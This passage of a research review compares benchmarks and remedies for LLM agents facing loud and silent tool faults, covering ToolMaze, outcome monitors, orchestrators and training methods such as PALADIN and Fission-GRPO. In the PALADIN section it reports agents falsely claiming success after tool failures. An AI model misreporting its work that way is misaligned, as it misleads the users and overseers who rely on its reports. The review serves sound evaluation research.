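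The tasks come in four types of 100 each. Tasks of the first type have only one route, so a permanent fault makes them impossible and the agent should stop and report the problem. In the second type, one step has a direct substitute. In the third, the agent has to replace a whole chain of tools with another. Tasks of the fourth type are the longest. They contain several such choices and average 11 calls, about twice as many as one-route tasks.

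All models get the same prewritten fault responses. Loud faults use different messages depending on how long the fault lasts, such as "Gateway Timeout" for a transient fault and "Tool Permanently Removed" for a permanent one. Although the design varies persistence and visibility independently, only loud faults indicate to the agent that the call failed and suggest whether a retry could work.

A language model wrote the silent faults, following instructions for nine classes of corruption:

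| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | A stock count of −5 |
| Leaked internal data | The text of a database query |
| Answer about something else | Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing |
| Summary that doesn't match the details | A count of 10 beside a list of two items |
| Internal contradiction | An item is available, but its stock is 0 |
| Missing essential field | A completed payment without a transaction number |
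| Broken business logic | A confirmed booking whose booking number is empty |
| Impossible dates | A record last updated before its creation |
| Contradicted facts | Beijing's currency is the yen |

The instructions required errors that common sense or basic logic could expose without an outside source. A wrong total of 48.00 would meet this requirement if it appeared beside prices that add up to 80.00, but not on its own. The instructions also required changes to the fields that later tools use, so that ignoring the error would have consequences.

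Most of the resulting faults seem detectable. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a rule-based checker that learned from clean runs what each tool's results normally look like. It flagged 79.6% of the silent faults in ToolMaze's harder tasks and only 1.39% of clean results. However, the checker had an advantage over the agents because it had learned from many normal results from the same tools.

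### Recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze's *recovery rate* covers only runs in which the agent encountered the fault:

recovery rate = (runs with the fault and a valid recovery) / (runs with the fault)

A recovery is valid if the agent retries a transient fault successfully, takes another route that works, or stops when no route is left. The agent doesn't have to finish the task. If it recovers from the fault and later makes an unrelated mistake, the recovery still counts.

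Leaving out runs without the fault is reasonable, but it means that the models' recovery rates are calculated on different sets of tasks. Judging by the published percentages for tasks with a direct substitute, Qwen3.5-35B encountered the loud transient fault in 62 of 100 runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 94. Qwen, the weaker model, failed or went astray before reaching the fault in many of its other runs, so its recovery rate is probably based on easier tasks.

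*Recovery cost* measures wasted calls. If a run succeeds, its cost is

1 − *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)

where *c* is the number of calls the agent makes from the first faulty result to the end, and *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that needs five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.20. A failed run costs 1.

However, the average recovery cost counts runs that never reached the fault as zero, which can make a weak model look efficient. With silent transient faults, Qwen3.5-35B has a lower recovery cost than GLM-5.1 (67% against 82%), although GLM-5.1 completed almost twice as many tasks (14.75% against 7.5%). The recovery rate is therefore the safer measure for comparing models.

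### Results in the four conditions

The table shows the average recovery rate of the nine models when the prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| | Transient | Permanent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.44% | 38.12% | 43.32 points |
| Silent | 27.69% | 17.58% | 10.11 points |
| Difference | 53.75 points | 20.54 points | |

A transient error and a permanent wrong value differ in both visibility and duration, and the gap between them is almost 64 points. How much of this gap comes from visibility depends on how long the fault lasts. Making a transient fault silent lowers performance by 53.75 points, compared with only 20.54 for a permanent one.

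Zhu and colleagues average these two differences and report that silent failures reduce recovery by about 37 points. Averaging gives transient and permanent faults equal weight, which may not match real use. Among the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, 1,889 described incorrect output and made the fault's persistence clear, and only one of these faults was transient. Bug reports under-represent brief faults, so the true share of transient faults is surely higher, but the condition with the largest gap may still be fairly rare.

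### Why a retry only helps an agent that doubts

In one of ToolMaze's published cases, which involves a cryptocurrency portfolio, the price tool returns a wrong price on the first call and would return the right one on the second. One model cross-checks the price, finds it implausible, calls the tool again and gets the correct figure. Another puts the wrong price straight into its calculation. One more call would have corrected the price for either model, but the second model didn't detect the error that would have prompted it to retry.

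With a loud fault, the error message supplies that reason. Suppose agents always notice a loud fault, notice a silent one with probability *d*, and are equally good at repairing any fault they have noticed. Then

0.277 = 0.814 × *d*

which gives *d* ≈ 0.34. On these assumptions, agents doubted about a third of the silent transient faults, even though the corruption was supposed to be obvious.

The same calculation helps explain why the gap is smaller for permanent faults, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a *floor effect*. Agents recover from only 38.12% of loud permanent faults, since they have to find another route or know when to stop, so the rate can't fall by more than 38.12 points when the fault becomes silent. If agents again noticed 34% of silent faults, the rate would fall from 38% to about 13%, a gap of 25 points. The actual gap is 20.5 points, so the lower starting rate explains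 most of the narrowing, and the smaller gap doesn't mean that agents are much better at noticing permanent wrong values.

The results by type of task suggest a reason for the remaining difference. These are averages for the six open-weight models, with the same prompt:

| Type of task | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 87% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
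| Direct substitute | 77% | 61% | 32% | 29% |
| Substitute chain | 85% | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Several choices | 63% | 23% | 17% | 10% |

In one-route tasks, agents did better with permanent silent faults than with transient ones. Stopping is correct in these tasks if the fault is permanent but premature if it is transient, so an agent that stops whenever a result looks odd gets credit only when the fault is permanent.

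When a direct substitute exists, persistence makes little difference to silent faults (32% versus 29%), because switching tools works for both. Agents that have to replace a whole chain do far worse with permanent faults, even loud ones.

### Does recovery improve more slowly with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success. They fitted a straight line to each measure against the total number of parameters in the six open-weight models. For every tenfold increase in size, success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points, a ratio of 3.66.

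Six models are few for such a precise figure, and they come from four developers, so the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in training as well as size. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B are a cleaner comparison because they belong to the same generation. The larger model is about eleven times the size of the smaller one, but with the standard prompt it solved 42.0% of clean tasks compared with 41.5%, and its recovery rate was 29.6% compared with 29.5%. Much of the slope for ordinary success comes from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 76% and 70% of the clean tasks.

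The recovery rate may also understate the benefit of model size, because it counts only the tasks in which a model reaches the fault. Stronger models reach it in more of the difficult tasks, while weaker models often fail earlier.

Smaller models from the Qwen3.5 family give a different ratio. *DynaWeave* (2026), which presents a training method, includes ToolMaze scores for three of these models before that training:

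| Model | Success on clean tasks | Success with faults | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42.50% | 12.13% | 18.97% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.25% | 21.25% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.75% | 26.38% | 29.83% |

From the smallest model to the largest, clean success rose by 22 points, about twice the 11-point rise in recovery. In relative terms, recovery improved slightly more, by 57% compared with 52%. The 9B model also solved far more clean tasks than Zhu and colleagues report for the 397B model of the same family. Size can hardly explain that, so the two studies probably ran the models with different settings, which can evidently matter more than a fortyfold difference in size.

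Results from other benchmarks are mixed. In Chen and colleagues' results, Qwen3-235B scored an average of 14.8 points higher than Qwen3-8B on clean tasks and 12.9 points higher with faults, over ten sets of tasks. On the four retail sets, the larger model's advantage was greater with faults than without them. They caution against reading their results as a scaling law, and success with faults also depends on ordinary ability. The results of *AgentRobustBench* (2026) are closer to ToolMaze's conclusion. In models based on Qwen3, clean accuracy rose with size, but the losses from two of the benchmark's four kinds of disturbance mostly stayed level or grew. Iannillo and colleagues found no clear effect of size.

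Model size alone probably doesn't make agents good at handling faults. But the factor of 3.66 describes these six models and this choice of measures, and there is little reason to expect the same factor with other models or measures.

### Why the two studies disagree about silent failures

ToolMaze shows recovery collapsing under silent failures, whereas Kraishan found that wrong values left end states almost unchanged. The two studies use the word "recovery" for different things. Kraishan compares the final state of the environment with that of a clean run, while ToolMaze checks how the agent dealt with the fault. Suppose the lookup returns 48.00 once and would return 80.00 on a retry. The two definitions can then give opposite verdicts on the same run:

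| What the agent does | Recovered by end state? | Recovered by ToolMaze's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that the order cost 48.00, with no refund due | Yes | No |
| Refunds 48.00 | No | No |
| Retries, reads 80.00 and refunds it | Yes | Yes |
| Retries, reads 80.00, then refunds the wrong customer | No | Yes |

(The end-state column assumes that the clean run handled the request correctly.)

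Cases like the one in the first row left Kraishan's end states intact. They should be rarer in ToolMaze, because it corrupts the fields that later tools need and every task includes a tool that takes an action, such as sending an email or booking a flight.

How long a failure lasts explains only part of the disagreement. Kraishan's wrong value appears once and later calls work normally, so the comparable condition in ToolMaze is the silent, transient fault. Half of ToolMaze's silent faults are permanent, which lowers its overall result, but agents recovered from only 27.69% of even the transient ones.

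The kinds of corruption also differ. Kraishan shifts numbers, drops list items or replaces fields, with no guarantee that the change is detectable or affects the task. ToolMaze's errors should be easier to notice, so subtler faults are not a good explanation for its lower recovery rate. It probably matters more that its errors affect something the task needs.

Panthi and Abdelfattah found that the choice of fault can greatly change how many tasks an agent completes. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with the benchmark's own silent faults, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 17.5% and V4 Pro completed 16.3%. The researchers then replaced those faults with eight other types, placed on the same tools and based on silent failures in a real system. The models completed 67.5% and 65.0% of the tasks, about the same as the 65% they managed on other ToolMaze tasks without any fault. Some of the difference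 may come from scoring. Agents carried a corrupted value forward in roughly a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

Results from Chen and colleagues also resemble Kraishan's. Their smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed 6% to 15% of retail tasks with loud faults, depending on the type of fault, but 21% to 34% with silent ones. In their setup, a loud fault prevents the tool from running, while a silent one lets it run and changes only what the agent reads. After a silent fault on a refund call, the customer already has the money, whereas after a loud one the agent still has to issue the refund. A benchmark that scores completed actions will therefore tend to rate silent faults as less harmful, even if agents notice them less often.

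## Using injected faults to test remedies

Suppose a developer adds a rule to the refund agent's software that holds any order whose total differs from the sum of its item prices. The rule always catches the error when the lookup for order 1042 returns a total of 48.00 with a lamp at 50.00 and a rug at 30.00. It misses an old copy of the order that lists only the lamp and a total of 50.00, because those numbers agree. It also holds every order paid for with a voucher, because the voucher makes the total lower than the sum of the prices.

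To evaluate a remedy, a tester has to run the agent with and without it on the same tasks and the same faults, add faults that the remedy's author did not have in mind, and run both versions on tasks without faults to count new false alarms. Comparing the runs task by task also shows how many tasks succeed only with the remedy and how many succeed only without it, which a difference between two averages can hide. Both versions need the same number of attempts and the same information. Otherwise the tester may credit the remedy with gains that came from an extra retry or a tip about which tool to try next.

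### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the prompt. Sun and colleagues' disclaimer helped some models with a broken calculator, and the hints in ToolBench-X helped a lot, but only someone who already knows the fault can write such hints. Two other experiments tested general wording that a company could use without knowing the fault, and got opposite results.

Zhu and colleagues ran ToolMaze with a standard prompt and with one that warns of tool failures. The warning raised every model's overall score, by 1.5 to 20.8 points according to the paper's text, although its results table puts the smallest gain at 1.0. The overall score averages task success, recovery rate and the inverse of recovery cost, so 20.8 points does not mean 20.8% more tasks completed. Task success, from the standard prompt to the warning, is easier to interpret:

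| Model | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.5% → 44.3% | 22.8% → 25.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 71.3% | 34.8% → 46.8% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 9.8% → 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% → 65.3% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |

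The warning helped with silent failures, at least in the stronger models. Gemini's success rate with silent transient faults rose more than sixfold but stayed well below the 71% it achieved on tasks without faults. MiniMax's success rate with these faults did not improve.

The warning tells the agent that tools may fail and that other combinations of tools may work. It instructs the agent to check that fields are present, values are reasonable and types are right, and to stop and report if no approach can complete a step. It also gives an example of such a report. The standard prompt contains none of this advice. It tells the agent to complete every sub-task, to take every fact from a tool call, never to report a step it has not carried out, and to keep its answer short.

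Part of the gain therefore comes from explaining how the test is scored. On one-route tasks with loud permanent faults, where stopping is correct, Gemini's success rose from 9% to 60%. But the scoring explanation can't account for all of the gain, because stopping doesn't count as success when the fault is transient, and Gemini still rose from 2% to 41% on the same tasks with silent transient faults. To succeed on those, it had to treat the result as unreliable and call the tool again.

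Zhu and colleagues report that they used the warning only in tasks with faults, so the experiment can't show whether the warning causes false alarms. They also ran the clean tasks twice, apparently with the same prompt, and a model's success rate differed by up to 3.5 points between the two runs. The smallest gains are therefore hard to tell from chance.

Kraishan added one line asking the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The two Claude Haiku 4.5 models treated 60.6% of silent failures as a problem without the line and 59.6% with it. Recovery and false alarms did not change either. Across all faults, detection rose by 0.6 percentage points in the ordinary model and 2.5 in the reasoning model, but neither change was statistically significant.

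I would not read this as a contradiction of ToolMaze.

The wordings differ in what the agent must check. An agent looking up an order for the first time doesn't expect a particular total, so 48.00 matches "what it expected" as well as 80.00 would. ToolMaze's text lists defects that an agent can look for without knowing the right answer. ToolMaze's faults were also written to be obvious, whereas Kraishan's altered numbers often were not. Kraishan's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly.

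The measures also differ, since Kraishan counted the trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem, while ToolMaze counted completed tasks and correct stops. Kraishan's result for silent failures is imprecise. It rests on about 95 trials with the line and 95 without it, which leaves a margin of roughly 14 points either way if the trials are independent, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result also comes from a single pair of models, which is weak evidence about other models given how much ToolMaze's gains varied between them.

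### Flagging a suspect result

Outcome Monitors, the rule-based checker that Panthi and Abdelfattah tried on ToolMaze, runs outside the model, so it does not depend on the model's attention. It learns its rules from clean results. If a number was positive in at least three of them and never zero or negative, the rule is that it must be positive. Other rules cover which fields are always present, which categories occur, which fields repeat an input of the call, and which pairs of numbers follow a fixed linear relation. The rules for ToolMaze came from 400 clean tasks, and no task was tested with rules learned from its own run. Building them took under two seconds and no calls to a language model.

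When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged and attaches a note, which Panthi and Abdelfattah call a receipt. The receipt names the broken rule and lists tools that could help, usually the original tool and its substitutes. The agent can follow or ignore it. For order 1042, a monitor could flag a negative total or the wrong order number, but a lone 48.00 would pass because it is an ordinary positive number.

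Panthi and Abdelfattah compared agents with and without the monitor on the same tasks and faults:

| Test | Completed without monitor | Completed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze's silent faults, four models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| The same faults, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| τ-bench retail, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| τ-bench retail, payment that doesn't match the items | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
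| AppWorld (simulated everyday apps), missing fields and wrong types | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Faults based on real incidents, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| ToolMaze without faults, two models | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

(The τ-bench and AppWorld rows are for DeepSeek V4 Flash.)

Both groups in the ToolMaze comparison had the prompt with the warning, so the rise from 10.9% to 28.1% is in addition to any effect of the warning. The monitor turned 62 failed runs into successes and 7 successful runs into failures. It still helped when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before acting.

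The monitor helped with faults that usually stop the agent from finishing. It made no overall difference with the mismatched payment, the case closest to the refund example. Nine of those tasks succeeded only with the monitor, and nine succeeded only without it. Agents already completed 70% of them despite the fault, so the monitor had less room to improve the success rate.

### Faults the monitor was not built for

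The monitor's rules could express the τ-bench and AppWorld faults. The eight incident-based fault types were a harder test, because their author had not seen the rules. Detection fell from about 80% on ToolMaze's own faults to 46% on these. The monitor caught 83% of faults in structured values, but only 22% of those inside plausible text. It missed all eight cases of cut-off text and eight of the nine cases in which one reference number replaced another.

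The monitor raised few false alarms, flagging 1.39% of correct results in ToolMaze. If one result in twenty were wrong, about three quarters of its flags would be correct, compared with roughly a tenth for Kraishan's agents. At the lower detection rate of 46%, about 64% of the monitor's flags would be correct. It also flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public web tools, and some of the flagged responses were errors that the tool had marked as successes.

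Rare false alarms can still do harm. In the clean ToolMaze runs, 14 of 114 received at least one, and although the number of completed tasks stayed the same, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. Whether the monitor helps overall depends on how common faults are. If a share *π* of tasks contain a fault, and the monitor changes success by *g* points on those tasks and by *c* points on clean ones, the overall change is

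*πg* + (1 − *π*)*c*

With the measured values, *g* = 17.2 and *c* = 0, this is never negative. But the lower ends of the 95% intervals are 11.25 for *g* and −5.26 for *c*, and with those values the monitor helps only if *π* is above about 0.32. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the monitor does slight harm in a service where silent faults are rare.

### Which part of the note helps

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested parts of the receipt separately, on 57 further ToolMaze tasks with two models. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with a general warning attached to every tool result, and 43 with both the warning and the list of recovery tools. The warning, that the result might be unreliable and should be verified, was about as general as Kraishan's line and had about as little effect. Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference either, though the test could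 have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points.

The list gave the agents information they otherwise lacked, because none of ToolMaze's 270 tool descriptions identifies substitutes for the tool. No group of agents received the list without a warning, so part of the monitor's benefit may come from this information rather than from detecting faults. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that had the list in its prompt from the start.

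The monitor did beat a more expensive alternative, in which a second model reviewed each call before it ran. On another 80 tasks with two models, agents working alone completed 29 of 160 runs, compared with 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the monitor. The reviewer raised the cost from $1.85 to $11.09, while the monitor raised it to $1.98. The reviewer was adapted from a published method, and further tuning might improve its results.

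### Letting software choose the recovery

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* moves the decision about how to recover from the agent to an orchestrator, the software that runs the agent's steps. The orchestrator watches for signs of failure, infers the type of failure and picks a matching response. It retries after a timeout, repairs malformed input, refetches stale data and cross-checks sources that disagree, then verifies the outcome. Limits on attempts, time and cost keep it from retrying forever.

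On a benchmark of 100 tasks with simulated tools, the orchestrator reached 98.8% success, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried and 93.8% for software that made a whole new plan after each failure. More attempts don't explain the orchestrator's lead, which was larger when each method had a single recovery attempt (94.0%, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning). Choosing the right response evidently matters most when only one recovery attempt is allowed. But the orchestrator recovers only from types of failure that its designers defined in advance, and the same people designed the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle failures they didn't anticipate.

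The orchestrator relies on a verifier to catch plausible wrong values. With one, its rate of silent failures fell to 0.0%, while methods that did no verification returned wrong but plausible answers more often. This comparison shows the value of the verifier, but not of the rest of the orchestrator's design. It would be fairer to compare the orchestrator with plain retries that use the same verifier.

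A verifier can also catch only the errors that its information reveals, so it would need the payment record to catch a lone total of 48.00. The rate is the share of completed answers that were wrong and that the system returned without detecting a problem, so a system can also lower it by withholding answers. To learn whether the system found the correct value, a tester has to look at task success under the same faults.

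### PALADIN

Models can be trained to recover from tool failures. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, injected failures such as timeouts, error codes and malformed outputs into recorded tool-use runs. GPT-5 then wrote a recovery from the point of failure, producing more than 50,000 examples. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on these examples, giving extra weight to the recovery steps. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies its listed recovery.

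The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from. The CRITIC baseline is modelled on a method of that name, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. In this experiment, the baseline received recovery instructions 70% of the time.

| Model | Untrained | PALADIN without the lookup | CRITIC baseline | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
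| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |

Training on failures clearly helped, since models trained only on successful runs recovered from only between 33% and 51% of failures. But in all four cases the CRITIC baseline did better than the trained model without its lookup. As with the monitor's list of tools, much of the benefit seems to come from telling the agent what to do next. PALADIN also made agents less likely to claim success falsely. Gemma did so after 71% of failures before training and 17% after it.

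Vuddanti and colleagues also tested errors that the stored examples did not include, and report that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. But the recovery rates they give for unseen errors are identical to those in their main test for all four models, so it is unclear how well the method generalises. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training examples and graded the results against a guide to the expected recoveries. This setup favours models that have learned to recover the way GPT-5 does.

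The results provide little evidence about silent failures because the main scores pool all types of error. The lookup also starts only after the system has detected an error, so a silent failure such as a total of 48.00 would not trigger it.

### Fission-GRPO

A fixed set of examples can go out of date as a model improves and starts making different mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on its current mistakes. The method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average, so there are none to favour when every attempt fails equally.

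Fission-GRPO trains a model to recover from its own bad tool calls rather than from broken tools. When a call fails, a second model that can see the correct call writes a realistic error message that points to the mistake without giving away the answer. The first model then makes several new attempts with its failed call and the message in view, and training favours the attempts that fix the problem.

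On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. After at least one error, the model trained with Fission-GRPO was 5.7 percentage points more likely to succeed than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. Extra training doesn't account for the gain, since ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates reached only 41.75%. The content of the error messages also mattered, as Fission-GRPO reached only 44.0% when every mistake received the same general message.

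The gains carried over to other tools. The same model solved 51.3% of τ-bench's retail tasks, compared with 39.1% after ordinary GRPO. But these benchmarks also return error messages, so they don't test silent failures. In Fission-GRPO's recovery exercises, an error message always follows the mistake, so the model is never trained to recognise errors in calls that appear to have worked. There is no obvious reason why it should get better at this.

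### Training without the test's faults

*AgentRobustBench* includes the most direct test of unseen faults. Its training method, ToolRL-DR, uses reinforcement learning on tasks with 16 kinds of altered input, none of them tool failures. Examples are typos, reworded tool descriptions and decoy tools with the same name as the right one. The test replaces the result of the agent's first call with a timeout, an HTTP error, malformed JSON or a message that a parameter is no longer valid, and checks whether the agent's next call is correct.

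The comparison uses one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last column follows from the published clean scores and drops:

| Training | Clean tasks solved | Solved after a tool failure |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitating clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

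*AgentRobustBench* reports that training on altered tasks (ToolRL-DR) left a gap of 23.1 points between clean and faulty performance, about 27% smaller than the 31.5 points left by training on clean tasks. But the gap was only 23.7 points before either kind of training, so ToolRL-DR mostly avoided the damage that clean training does. Its gain over the original model is about 4 points. The second row shows the risk of training agents only on runs in which everything works. Imitating clean examples left the clean score almost unchanged but nearly eliminated the ability to recover.

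The improvement seems to come from persistence. The model trained on altered tasks gave up without another call in 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean tasks, but its wrong calls rose from 428 to 462. The benchmark favors persistence because every failure clears after one call, and a correct retry earns full credit even after an HTTP 403, which normally means the agent should not repeat the request. None of the test's faults is a plausible wrong value, such as the refund agent's total of 48.00. Persistence would not help in that case because the agent would see no failure.
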